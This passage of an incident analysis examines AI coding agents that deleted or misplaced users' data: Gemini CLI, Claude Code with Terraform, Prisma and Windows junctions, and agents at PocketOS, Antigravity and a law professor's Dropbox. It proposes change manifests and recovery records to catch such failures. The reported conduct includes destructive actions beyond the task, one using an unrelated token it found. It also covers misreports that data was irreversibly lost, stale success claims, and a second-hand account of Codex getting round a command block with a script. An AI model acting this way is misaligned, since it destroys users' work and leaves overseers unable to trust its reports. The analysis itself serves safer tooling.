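On Windows, a path that starts with a single backslash starts from the top of the current drive. The two dots then refer to the parent of the top level, which has no parent, so they have no effect. The result is `C:\anuraag_xyz project\`. mkdir would have created that folder without an error, and the move commands would have put the files in it.

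This is an inference, and a test on the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI could refute it. It explains the lack of errors, the empty original folder, the unchanged desktop and where Gupta found the files. Ukv's idea that the tool reached the project through a link elsewhere on the disk could also explain them if the link was at the top of the drive, but there is no sign of such a link.

A user of Cursor, another AI coding tool, reported a similar but much worse accident on the company's forum, in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. Unlike Gupta's agent, which was only moving files, this one was trying to remove an empty folder from the desktop. It passed the path to cmd.exe with backslashes before the quotation marks, and the deletion started from the root of the C: drive. The user had to reinstall Windows.

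A Hacker News commenter advised against putting spaces in folder names, but assumed that spaces had played no part in Gupta's case. If the quotation marks were to blame, the problem began with the space in the folder name.

### What the agent got wrong

The agent had moved the files, but its first report wrongly said they were in the folder on the desktop. If mkdir and the moves did succeed on the C: drive, none of the success messages the agent received were false, because each command had worked as cmd.exe interpreted it.

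In its confession, the agent correctly said that it had sent the files to an unknown location. It should have stopped there, but it also said that the data was lost and the failure irreversible. Its evidence was that it could not find the files in the project folder, though it already knew they were no longer there. This was a misreport of recoverability. The agent hedged its claim that mkdir had failed with "likely", and this counts as an unsupported claim that was probably wrong.

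The agent's reason for not searching further was also weak. It said throughout the session that it could only see and interact with files inside the project folder, yet its shell commands had just moved files out of that folder. Even if it couldn't search elsewhere itself, it could have told Gupta to search the C: drive for one of the missing filenames, which would have taken a few minutes and, as it turned out, would have worked.

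Gupta believed the agent, then asked Gemini and Claude for more analysis. He later wrote that this "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole". Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent what went wrong. One said that the model will just act out how a person might answer. Another replied that it can read the session's history faster than the user can, and sometimes sees parts of it that the user can't. That is a reasonable defense, but it applies only when the history contains the answer. No command in this session had inspected the top of the C: drive, so rereading the history could not have revealed that the files were there.

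### The check Gupta proposed

Gupta mainly recommended a read-after-write check, arguing that the agent should have confirmed that the new folder existed before moving anything into it. Although his theory about the overwriting was wrong, this advice was right, because the folder was missing from the desktop whether mkdir had failed or had created it elsewhere.

After the wildcard move, the agent looked in the original folder and saw that the files were gone. It would have had to check the destination as well to know whether they had arrived.

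Such a check could also give the wrong result if the agent ran it through cmd.exe. If stray backslashes had sent mkdir to the C: drive, they could also have sent a check for `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` there, and the check would have reported that the folder existed. The agent would then have moved the files with more confidence than before. A safer check lists the contents of the desktop by its full path, ideally through the operating system's own file functions instead of cmd.exe, and looks for the new name in the list.

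Other commenters suggested ending the destination with a backslash, which makes Windows treat it as a folder. One tried this with a single file and a missing folder, and reported that Windows gave an error and moved no files. Adding the backslash is a good habit and would prevent the renaming Gupta feared, but it would not have helped him here if the folder did exist elsewhere on the drive.

### What a manifest would have shown

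These listings are inferences from commenters' descriptions of the transcript and from where Gupta found the files. They assume that the software around the agent listed both folders by their full paths before the first command and after each later one.

| When | Original folder | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Before mkdir | Files and subfolders | No "anuraag_xyz project" |
| After mkdir | Unchanged | Still no "anuraag_xyz project" |
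| After the wildcard move | Subfolders only | Still no "anuraag_xyz project" |
| After the last subfolder moved | Empty | Still no "anuraag_xyz project" |

At the second row, mkdir had reported no error, but the desktop had not changed and every file was still in its original place. If Gemini CLI had stopped there, the only damage would have been a stray empty folder. Gupta or the agent could then have tried again with a full path or made the folder by hand.

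In the third row, the files had left one folder without arriving in the other. That result would have been less welcome but still useful, because it rules out both an aborted move and overwritten files on the desktop. It would also have been a good reason to leave the subfolders where they were.

A preview would probably not have helped Gupta, unlike in the Replit case, where the best time to intervene was before the command ran. Software that worked out the destination from the agent's text would have resolved the two dots correctly and shown a new folder on the desktop, which was what he wanted, so he would have approved it. If the fault lay in how the command reached cmd.exe, it took effect only when the command ran, and only a record made afterwards could have caught it.

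Two folder listings still leave a gap in the manifest, because they show that files disappeared but not where they went. An accurate entry would read "removed from the original folder, destination not found" and give no means of recovery. That is better than "irreversible", but it wouldn't have led Gupta to the C: drive. For that, the software would need a record of the moves themselves. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, can keep one in its change journal, which logs the file's old and new folders for each rename, and a move within one drive is a rename.

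With that record, the final entries would have been simple:

- **Operation:** move, once for each file and subfolder.
- **Exact target:** from the original folder to its new location on the C: drive, probably inside `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.
- **Before and after values:** the same contents at a different path.
- **Source of the record:** the file system's change journal.
- **Means of recovery:** move it back.

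Even at hand-over, a manifest would have corrected both of the agent's reports. It would have shown Gupta that the files were in the wrong place, and there would have been no talk of irreversible failure. Unlike in most cases of this kind, a late manifest would have been nearly as good as an early one, because misplaced files don't get harder to move back. The risk was that Gupta would give up on the files, or clear away an unfamiliar folder at the top of the drive without looking inside.

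### What protection Gemini CLI offered

In 2025, Gemini CLI showed the user a short description of each shell command. It now shows the description for confirmation, according to *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* in its documentation. For the reason given above, a careful user would probably have confirmed every command in this session.

Some commenters blamed Gupta's request. One argued that people should start the agent in a project folder and only have it change files there, and that asking it to rename that folder broke this rule. But the tool didn't enforce the rule for shell commands. The agent could also have followed the rule by creating the new folder inside the old one, which is how WinBuzzer understood the request.

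Gemini CLI can also save checkpoints if the user has turned the feature on, and the user can list and restore them with `/restore`. Each checkpoint's name typically includes the file the agent was about to modify and the tool it was about to use, so the feature seems to be built around edits to individual files. It is doubtful that it would have saved anything before `move *`, which names no file.

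Gemini CLI also has a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* lists three versions, which use macOS Seatbelt, Docker and Podman. Seatbelt works only on Macs, so on Windows Gupta would have needed Docker or Podman. Both run programs in a container, which has its own file system and can access only the folders that someone shares with it.

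One commenter asked why Gupta hadn't used the sandbox. The sandbox would have kept the agent away from the real C: drive, but it might have made the outcome worse. If the container shared only the project folder, the folder's parent would have been in the container's own storage. Moving the files there would have taken them out of the shared folder, and deleting the container would then have destroyed them.

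The biggest relevant change since 2025 is that Gemini CLI now runs Windows commands through PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command interpreter, instead of cmd.exe, according to its current documentation. This prevents the misinterpretation that probably misdirected Gupta's files, but quotation marks can still cause other problems. A proposed code change on GitHub would make the tool prefer PowerShell 7 to the older version that comes with Windows, partly because only PowerShell 7 has a fix for how it passes arguments to other programs. People who haven't installed PowerShell 7 would keep the old behavior.

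## What happened when agents changed the live system and believed it was something else?

The agents destroyed the live system and then, in the cases below, told the truth about it. Gupta's agent had picked the right files and sent them to the wrong place. In three incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the wrong things to delete: a live cloud setup, a live database, and about 48,000 working files. Each time, the agent used a name or an address that led somewhere it should not have gone. (An agent at the company PocketOS made a similar mistake of scope when it deleted a storage volume that, according to Futurism, held the production database.)

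### The wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On February 26, 2026, he was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He published a timeline about a week later as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

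Grigorev manages his infrastructure with Terraform, which works like this:

1. The user writes a configuration, which lists the resources they want, such as a network and a database.
2. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the real cloud resource that corresponds to each name in the configuration.
3. The command `terraform plan` compares the two, checks the recorded resources in the cloud, and prints what Terraform would create, change or destroy. It doesn't carry out any of it.
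4. `terraform apply` makes the changes, normally after the user types "yes".
5. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file, also normally after a "yes".

Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources that are missing from the state file, so the same command can have very different effects depending on which state file is in the folder. Three versions of the state file were involved that night.

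| State file in the folder | Effect of apply | Effect of destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, as on Grigorev's new laptop | Builds everything again | Deletes nothing |
| New, after an interrupted apply | Builds whatever is still missing | Deletes the duplicates |
| Old, from his previous computer | Adds the new site's few resources | Deletes the production system |

Grigorev thought his Terraform state file was in cloud storage, but it was still on his old computer. When the agent ran a plan, it listed about a hundred resources to create, and he had expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that doesn't ask for permission, so it was already applying the plan while he puzzled over the number. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent correctly answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

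He then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the Rootly interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Neither account records whether he saw a list.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder over from the old computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. He didn't notice. Some duplicates were hard to delete, and the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` instead. It explained that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them that way "would be cleaner and simpler".

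This would have been a sensible suggestion with the new state file. With the old one, it gave a false assurance about the target, and that is the only false statement by the agent in Grigorev's account. In fact, if the old file completely replaced the new one, the command could not have deleted any duplicates, because Terraform no longer had a record of them. It would have deleted exactly what Grigorev had asked the agent to spare. (This is an inference from how Terraform works. His post says the command wiped out "more than just the temporary duplicates".)

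Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading. He opened the AWS console and saw that the database, network, servers and load balancers were gone. When he asked the agent where the database was, it plainly said that the database had been deleted. This was accurate, but neither account mentions a warning before he asked. The automatic snapshots were gone too. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

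Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, calls the root cause a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because `terraform destroy` could not have deleted production until the missing state file was restored.

Grigorev doesn't blame the agent, which had advised him to keep the two projects separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw it run the destroy command and let it continue. According to Rootly's summary, he approved the command, but the agent was in a mode that skips permission requests, so the command would run unless he stopped it.

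### A scratch database that was the live one

On July 28, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The developer wrote on Reddit that they had decided to try Claude Code and that it wiped the database "within 10 mins". One report collected in the entry wrongly dates the incident to early August, since two articles about it came out on July 30.

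One of those is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), published on the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages. They had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the content and the schema (the structure of the tables). The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database schemas.

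The other article, by Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, is on Prisma's own blog and explains the trap:

1. A project stores its schema changes as migrations, which are files of database commands that run in order.
2. To work out what schema the migrations add up to, older versions of Prisma replay all of them in a second database, the shadow database.
3. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is meant to be disposable.
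4. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address.

The agent supplied the address of the live database. Prisma wiped it and began rebuilding the schema from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database, Prisma dropped every table, while Madden describes every table as empty. Most likely, Prisma dropped all 22 and recreated 20 empty ones.

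According to Antipov's headline, the model confused production with a test environment, but that may be too specific. The agent's job was to repair the live database, so it could have known which address it was using but misunderstood what Prisma would do with an address in that field. The full trace would probably settle this, but it isn't public.

The agent reported the damage promptly and accurately. According to Antipov, it interrupted its routine updates to say that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer, without being asked, that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame. None of the published accounts quotes an earlier message that misdescribed the target, so on the available evidence the agent misreported nothing.

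The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill the site.

### A test copy full of links

In the September case, a developer gave more careful instructions while using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

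The developer described the incident in a Reddit post that had disappeared by September 25, when TechRadar covered it in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the details survive mostly in press reports. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest technical account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something": Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files). The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first, but the mirror contained 614 directory junctions.

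A junction is a Windows folder that is really a link to another folder. Suppose that `C:\mirror\prices` is a junction leading to `C:\live\prices`:

1. A script opens `C:\mirror\prices` and asks what is inside.
2. Windows follows the link and lists the files in `C:\live\prices`.
3. The script deletes `C:\mirror\prices\2019.csv`. Only one such file exists, and it is the original.
4. The script moves on. Every path it used began with `C:\mirror`.

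The agent's script went inside junctions and deleted the files there. A safer script would check whether each folder is a junction and, if so, remove only the link. The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as part of the live project.

Nobody has independently confirmed those figures. The script also deleted files in the project's `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project history, so some of the 48,218 may be Git's internal files rather than the developer's own work. Losing those internal files was still serious because, according to InternetUA, Git's index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could list thousands of filenames but not restore the files. The developer had no current copy on a remote server.

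After the script finished, the agent addressed the developer by name, told them to stop and read, and said "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). Like the agent in the Supabase case, it reported the problem itself, and it had in fact broken something.

The developer is not known to have recovered the files. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies (saved earlier versions of files, unrelated to Prisma's shadow database), but it is unclear from the reports whether the developer tried them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

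It is hard to find a false statement by the agent in this case either. It had permission to delete the old mirror and, judging by the paths it used, it deleted nothing else. But the mirror was only partly a copy, because it also contained junctions. The reports don't explain who put them there or whether the developer remembered them.

### Names and resolved targets

A change manifest needs the exact target of each operation, but an exact name isn't always enough. For example, the full path `C:\mirror\prices\2019.csv` is misleading. The manifest should also give the resolved target, meaning the real object the software reaches after following every link, address and lookup.

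The entries below are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Name the agent used | Resolved target | What could have identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The resources created through Terraform | The live database, network and servers in Grigorev's AWS account | Resource IDs and creation dates from AWS |
| Supabase | Shadow database | The live Supabase database, with 22 tables in use | The project ID in the address, and row counts |
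| The mirror | The old mirror | The live project, including its `.git` folder | The final path of each folder, from Windows |

A creation date in this field would have helped distinguish the duplicates from the originals, because the duplicates were no more than about an hour old, while the course platform held two and a half years of records. The two Terraform state files came from the same configuration, so a duplicate and its original would normally have had the same Terraform name. The account number wouldn't have helped either, because Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account.

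In the Supabase case, software could compare the shadow database's address with the live database's address and stop if they matched. But Supabase can provide more than one address for the same database, so comparing the text alone might miss a match. Counting rows is a useful second check, because if a supposedly disposable database contains users and reviews, the shadow address probably points to the wrong database.

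Blocking actions by their resolved target also works better than blocking them by command name. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev retells a Twitter post in which a rule stopped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from running a deletion command, so Codex wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but the agent in the mirror case also deleted the files with a script it wrote. Few people would think to ban `prisma migrate diff`, the command that wiped the Supabase database, because its purpose is to compare two schemas.

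Grigorev has since switched on AWS's deletion protection for the database. This stops AWS from deleting the database whatever command or nickname the agent uses, although an agent with enough access could switch the protection off first. Keeping the agent away from production altogether is a stronger safeguard. Grigorev recommends this for anything serious, but he has kept a single AWS account because he works alone and doesn't want the overhead. His development and production databases had also shared one Terraform state file, a weakness similar to the shared database at Replit. The developer with the mirror had fewer options. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

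### Did anyone see a preview?

Grigorev saw the list of a hundred resources and realized that something was wrong. He would have avoided the incident if the agent had waited for his answer.

Nobody seems to have read the second preview. Terraform also makes a plan before it destroys anything, and `terraform plan -destroy` prints that plan without acting on it. In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform didn't wait for a "yes". The list of resources would probably have appeared in the output just as the deletion started, and he doesn't mention anyone reading it in either of his accounts. He knew the project well and had noticed the odd number earlier, so he would have had a good chance of spotting the course database in a list of leftover duplicates.

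Grigorev asked for a list when the agent was going to delete the duplicates one at a time. The agent then changed both the method and the state file. Approval of a list for one operation shouldn't carry over to another. Terraform can enforce this if the user saves a plan to a file and applies only that file, because it rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since. A destroy plan saved before the agent unpacked the archive should have failed if applied afterwards. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

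The Supabase case complicates the advice to use previews, because the agent destroyed the database by running one. `prisma migrate diff` only prints a comparison, but Prisma needed a database it could wipe to produce that comparison. A preview is therefore safe only if generating it can't change anything that matters.

Madden argues that accidents like this are failures of tools, not agents. He is promoting Prisma 8, a new version of the tool, but he has a point about a configuration field where one wrong address silently erases a database. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and works out migrations without connecting to any database. Its command for directly updating a database lists every operation that would destroy data, and the user's consent covers only those operations.

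Another of Prisma 8's safeguards is weaker than Madden suggests. Each database carries a marker that records its schema version, and a migration will not run unless the database is at the right starting version. Madden says this stops a migration when someone has supplied the wrong connection address, but it would not if a test database and the live one were at the same version. The user would still need to see which database the address led to.

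There is no sign of a preview in the mirror case. A complete one would have run to 55,550 lines, each beginning with the mirror's path, and nobody would have read it to the end. Grouping the files by resolved location would have reduced it to two lines:

- Old mirror: 7,332 files to delete
- Live project: 48,218 files to delete

The developer could have read that in a few seconds and would surely have said no.

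### Could a later list have helped?

The script deleted about 540 files a second. If the developer had been watching a live list and had taken ten seconds to notice the problem and stop the script, they would have lost about 5,400 files. A person can't supervise deletion at that speed, but software can check each file just before deleting it, by resolving its path and stopping at the first one outside the mirror.

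The developer wouldn't have learned of the deletion any sooner from a list made just after the 103 seconds than from the agent's own message, but the list could have helped with recovery. Deleted files often remain on a disk until something overwrites them, and with a list of the 48,218 original paths, the developer would have known what to look for. In the Supabase case, Prisma wiped the database at the start of the run, so a later list could not have saved anything, though row counts for each table would have shown how much data had to be rebuilt.

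A list made after `terraform destroy` would have saved Grigorev a few minutes at most, since he soon noticed that the site was down. But a list made after the previous step, when the agent unpacked the archive and overwrote one small file, could have prevented the deletion. It would have shown that this state file listed the duplicates before the change and the production system after it. Nothing in production had changed yet, so Grigorev could still have restored the previous state file.

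## Why do agents get it wrong whether lost data can be recovered?

Agents misjudge whether lost data can be recovered because the answer usually depends on information in systems they can't read. Recovery requires a copy that is recent enough, is still within its retention period, and wasn't deleted along with the original. The agent's trace often contains none of this information. An agent that deletes a database may receive the same success message whether the provider has erased the data or will keep it for another month.

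Data can look permanently lost when it is still recoverable. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, remove temporary Office files, and it also deleted a folder of photos. It used terminal commands, so nothing went to the Trash. iCloud had already synced the change, and there was no Time Machine backup. The photos therefore seemed to be gone, but iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to the feature that restores them.

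Proving that data is lost is much harder than proving that it can be recovered. One working copy is enough to show that it can be recovered, but showing that it is lost requires ruling out every copy, including those on other companies' servers. An agent's records will therefore almost never support "this can't be recovered", but they can support "I found no way to restore this, and here is where I looked".

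### Two errors with different costs

When an agent wrongly says that data is lost, as Replit's did, the user may give up on recovering it or accidentally destroy the surviving copy, for instance by saving new files to a disk that still holds the old ones.

When an agent wrongly says that data is safe, any real chance of rescue may expire while the user carries on with other work.

Suppose a provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours and an agent deletes a table at 3 p.m. on a Friday. The user has until 3 p.m. on Sunday to restore it. They will miss that deadline if they believe the table is lost and spend the weekend retyping it, or if they believe there is a permanent backup and plan to restore it on Monday.

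The second error is probably harder to catch. People who have just lost something important tend to look for a way to recover it even when an agent says there is none, as Lemkin did when he tried the rollback, but someone who thinks the data is safe has no reason to check. Still, the clear misreports of recoverability at Replit and in Gupta's session were both of the first kind.

The right first steps are to stop writing to the affected system, ask whoever runs the storage what copies exist, and find out when they expire. These steps are the same whether or not the data can be recovered, so an agent can recommend them while admitting it doesn't know.

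### PocketOS: the agent made no claim, and the people guessed wrong

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The best source on the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane.

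The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use.

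Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway token, and both reproduce the same single command, which names one volume. The backups disappeared as a side effect. Some retellings get this wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key and went looking for the backups after deleting the database.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, and called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". That describes volume deletion in general. In the text Crane published, the agent doesn't claim anything about whether PocketOS could recover this particular database, so the agent didn't misreport recoverability.

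Even as a general remark, "irreversible" was only partly right. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that a volume deleted from the company's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while the API deleted it immediately, with no way to undo the deletion. An agent would have needed to know the rule for the method it used as well as the rule for the product. Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

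The people involved had as much trouble as any agent telling whether the data could be recovered. Crane wrote that the agent had deleted all volume-level backups and that three months of reservations were gone. He had good reason to think so, since Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups" and the newest backup he could find was three months old. He had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He suspected that it wasn't, or that Railway was scrambling to invent a way to recover the data.

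The data was recovered. On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Neither company has published row counts, so the claim of a full recovery depends on Railway's statement, though Crane's relief suggests that nothing important was missing.

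Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored. The most likely source is what he calls "disaster backups", which Railway keeps off-site for every customer in case of events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data center. Crane doesn't mention them in his post and may not have known about them. The dashboard may also have misled him, because Abdelwahab says the agent's request triggered a cascading delete that made the backups "look unavailable" there.

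So Railway was the only party that could have known, and it took days to give an answer. (Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's early messages indicated it could not recover the data. Crane's own account is milder and says only that he hadn't received a yes or a no.)

Not knowing whether the lost data could be recovered, Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Much of that work was necessary anyway, because people were arriving to collect cars two days before the data came back. But the restored database lacked PocketOS's newest customers, whom Stripe was still billing, and Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. When the full database returned, someone presumably also had to merge it with the data added to the old copy over the weekend. If Railway had told Crane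 on Friday evening that an off-site copy existed, he might have used a temporary booking sheet instead of running the business on old data.

### Baude: the agent pointed to the right place

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page references in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

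PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) ("You have the right to be angry") prints the message in Polish translation. Translated back into English, it says that the agent deleted the files by accident, that they cannot be restored, and that the agent found one wrong citation but did not edit the notes. The Polish phrase for "cannot be restored" is impersonal and implies that nobody can restore the files. The original may well have been "I can't restore them", which would have been a narrower claim and quite possibly true.

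The narrower reading fits better with a report on the Cypriot site City, which describes Baude's screenshot as showing Claude apologizing and suggesting that he recover the files through Dropbox. It would be odd for one message to call the files unrecoverable and then explain how to recover them. But there may have been two messages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as writing "You're right to be angry", which sounds like a reply to a complaint. If the first message meant that nobody could restore the files, it was a misreport that the agent soon corrected, but the available evidence doesn't settle whether it meant that.

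Baude recovered everything from Dropbox. Only Dropbox could have known for certain that the old versions were there. The agent may have suggested looking there because it saw the word "Dropbox" in the folder's path, but it couldn't tell from the path what Baude would find. Its suggestion was about as good as an agent can make without access to the storage provider's records.

Syncing the folder would not have been enough to save Baude's files, because Dropbox copies deletions as well as edits. He needed Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The claim about access is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody has disclosed which Claude product he was using or what it could access.

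### Antigravity: an Undo button and an old build

The third case involves a product's promise of recovery more than an agent's. It comes from a single forum post of mid-2026, _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. Antigravity is Google's coding tool, and the user was reorganizing firmware, the software built into a device. The agent ran a batch edit equivalent to this line of Python:

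`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

The line is meant to read a file, transform the text and write it back. Python runs it in a different order:

1. It opens the file for writing, which empties it at once.
2. It opens the same file for reading and finds no text.
3. It transforms the empty text.
4. It writes the result to the file.

About 54 source files were processed this way, and many ended up with only a newline character. Git's diff showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. Reading each file into memory before opening it for writing would have avoided the problem. Writing the new text to a temporary file and replacing the original only once that file was complete, as _Z11 recommended, would have been better still.

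The post quotes no statement by the agent about recovery, but Antigravity offered a button labeled "Undo changes up to this point", which implies that the changes can be recovered. According to _Z11, pressing it had no visible effect and produced no error message. Antigravity may have tracked edits made with its own editing tool but not files changed by a script, though this is a guess. Git then restored the repository to its last commit (a saved version), and _Z11 lost the work done since.

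A Google employee replied that they couldn't reproduce the issue and asked for the prompt, the version, the operating system and any logs. The post includes none of these, so the only evidence for the incident is one anonymous user's account. But anybody can confirm that the line of Python empties a file by running it.

The agent had also reported a successful build, meaning that the source code had compiled into a working program. The build took place before the batch edit, so the report may have been true when the agent made it, but it was worthless as evidence about the files _Z11 had at the end. A C compiler will usually accept an empty file, but the program still needs the functions that used to be in it, so a new build would almost certainly have failed.

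Each check therefore needs a timestamp, and the timestamp has to be later than the last change. With invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | Last commit to Git |
| 14:00 | Last good edit |
| 14:05 | Build starts, and succeeds |
| 14:10 | Batch edit empties the files |
| 14:15 | The user reads "build successful" |

The relevant time is when the check started, because a build that ran from 14:05 to 14:12 could have read every file before the damage. The file system records when each file last changed, so software can compare that time with the check's start time without the agent's help.

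Backups follow a slightly different rule. A useful backup has to be newer than the last good edit and older than the damage, while the check that the backup still exists has to be newer than the damage. If g is the last good edit, b the backup, d the damage and s the start of the check, then full recovery needs

g < b < d < s

In the example, the commit at 13:00 fails the first part, so an hour of work is gone. Crane's backup failed it too, because it was three months old. PocketOS shows why the last part matters. Anyone who had listed the backups on Friday morning would have included the volume-level ones, but that list would have been wrong after the deletion.

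### The recoverability entry

In a change manifest, "means of recovery" is a single field. These cases suggest that it needs four parts:

- **Restore source:** the system that holds the copy, and when the copy expires.
- **Latest timestamp:** the most recent moment that the copy covers.
- **Agent's access:** whether the credentials the agent was using, or could find, would let it delete the copy too.
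- **Restore test:** when somebody last restored data from this source, and how long it took.

The entries below are inferences from the published accounts.

| | PocketOS | Antigravity | Baude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore source | Probably Railway's off-site disaster backup | Git repository | Dropbox version history |
| Latest timestamp | Not public, but apparently close to the deletion | The last commit, before some of the user's work | Not public, but late enough to restore every file |
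| Could the agent delete it? | It removed the volume's own backups from view; apparently not the off-site copy | Probably, if the repository was in the project folder | No, according to Cross |
| Restore test | None mentioned, and the real restore took days | None mentioned, and Undo failed when the user needed it | None mentioned |
| Who could fill it in | Railway | Git for the commit, Antigravity for Undo | Dropbox |

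Crane complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a token Crane thought was for domain names could delete his database and hide its backups. An agent asked whether its access could reach the backups would probably have relied on the token's stated purpose and answered wrongly, whereas Railway could have looked up the token's real permissions.

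This is also why the storage provider has to fill in the entry. An agent that lists only the backups it can see will tend to leave out the safest ones, because a backup is safest when the agent can't reach it, and the agent often can't see a backup it can't reach. The copies that saved PocketOS were of this kind, as was the hidden snapshot that AWS support found for Grigorev.

Giving the agent read-only access to the provider's list of backups would help, but not always. At Railway, the deletion apparently removed the backups from the dashboard's records while a usable copy survived elsewhere. A program that accurately copied the dashboard's list into a manifest would have written "none found", and a hurried reader would have concluded that none existed. The provider would have to base the manifest entry on a search of the storage itself and state whether that search covered every kind of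 copy.

Providers may resist listing disaster backups beside every deletion. These backups exist for fires and failed hardware, and a company that lists them comes close to promising that it will use them to fix customers' mistakes. Railway might reasonably prefer not to make that promise, but it could still have distinguished a guaranteed restore from a possible one and told the customer how soon to get in touch. That would have helped Crane, who went 30 hours without an answer.

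A provider could send all of this in its reply to the deletion request, where the agent and the manifest would both receive it. Under Railway's new 48-hour rule, a reply to a deletion at 3 p.m. on a Friday might look like this (the details are invented):

- **Restore source:** the deleted volume, which Railway will hold until 3 p.m. on Sunday
- **Latest timestamp:** 3 p.m. on Friday
- **Agent's access:** this token cannot shorten the 48 hours
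- **Restore test:** last tested nine days ago, took 20 minutes

The third line is the one to confirm first. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether a token with full account access could end the waiting period early. If it could, an agent might end it while trying to clean up after its first mistake.

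## How far can the published accounts be trusted?

The published accounts are usually right that data disappeared, but less reliable about how it happened. Most of the cases so far come from a post by the person who lost the data, with a few screenshots or quotations of the agent's messages. Reporters then repeated the story, usually without a full trace or any records from the vendor.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

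A post by the affected user is good evidence of a loss. Users know their own projects, and few people would invent an embarrassing accident. Their posts are weaker evidence of the cause, because they often weren't watching and may have got the explanation from an agent, as Gupta did with his mistaken theory about Windows.

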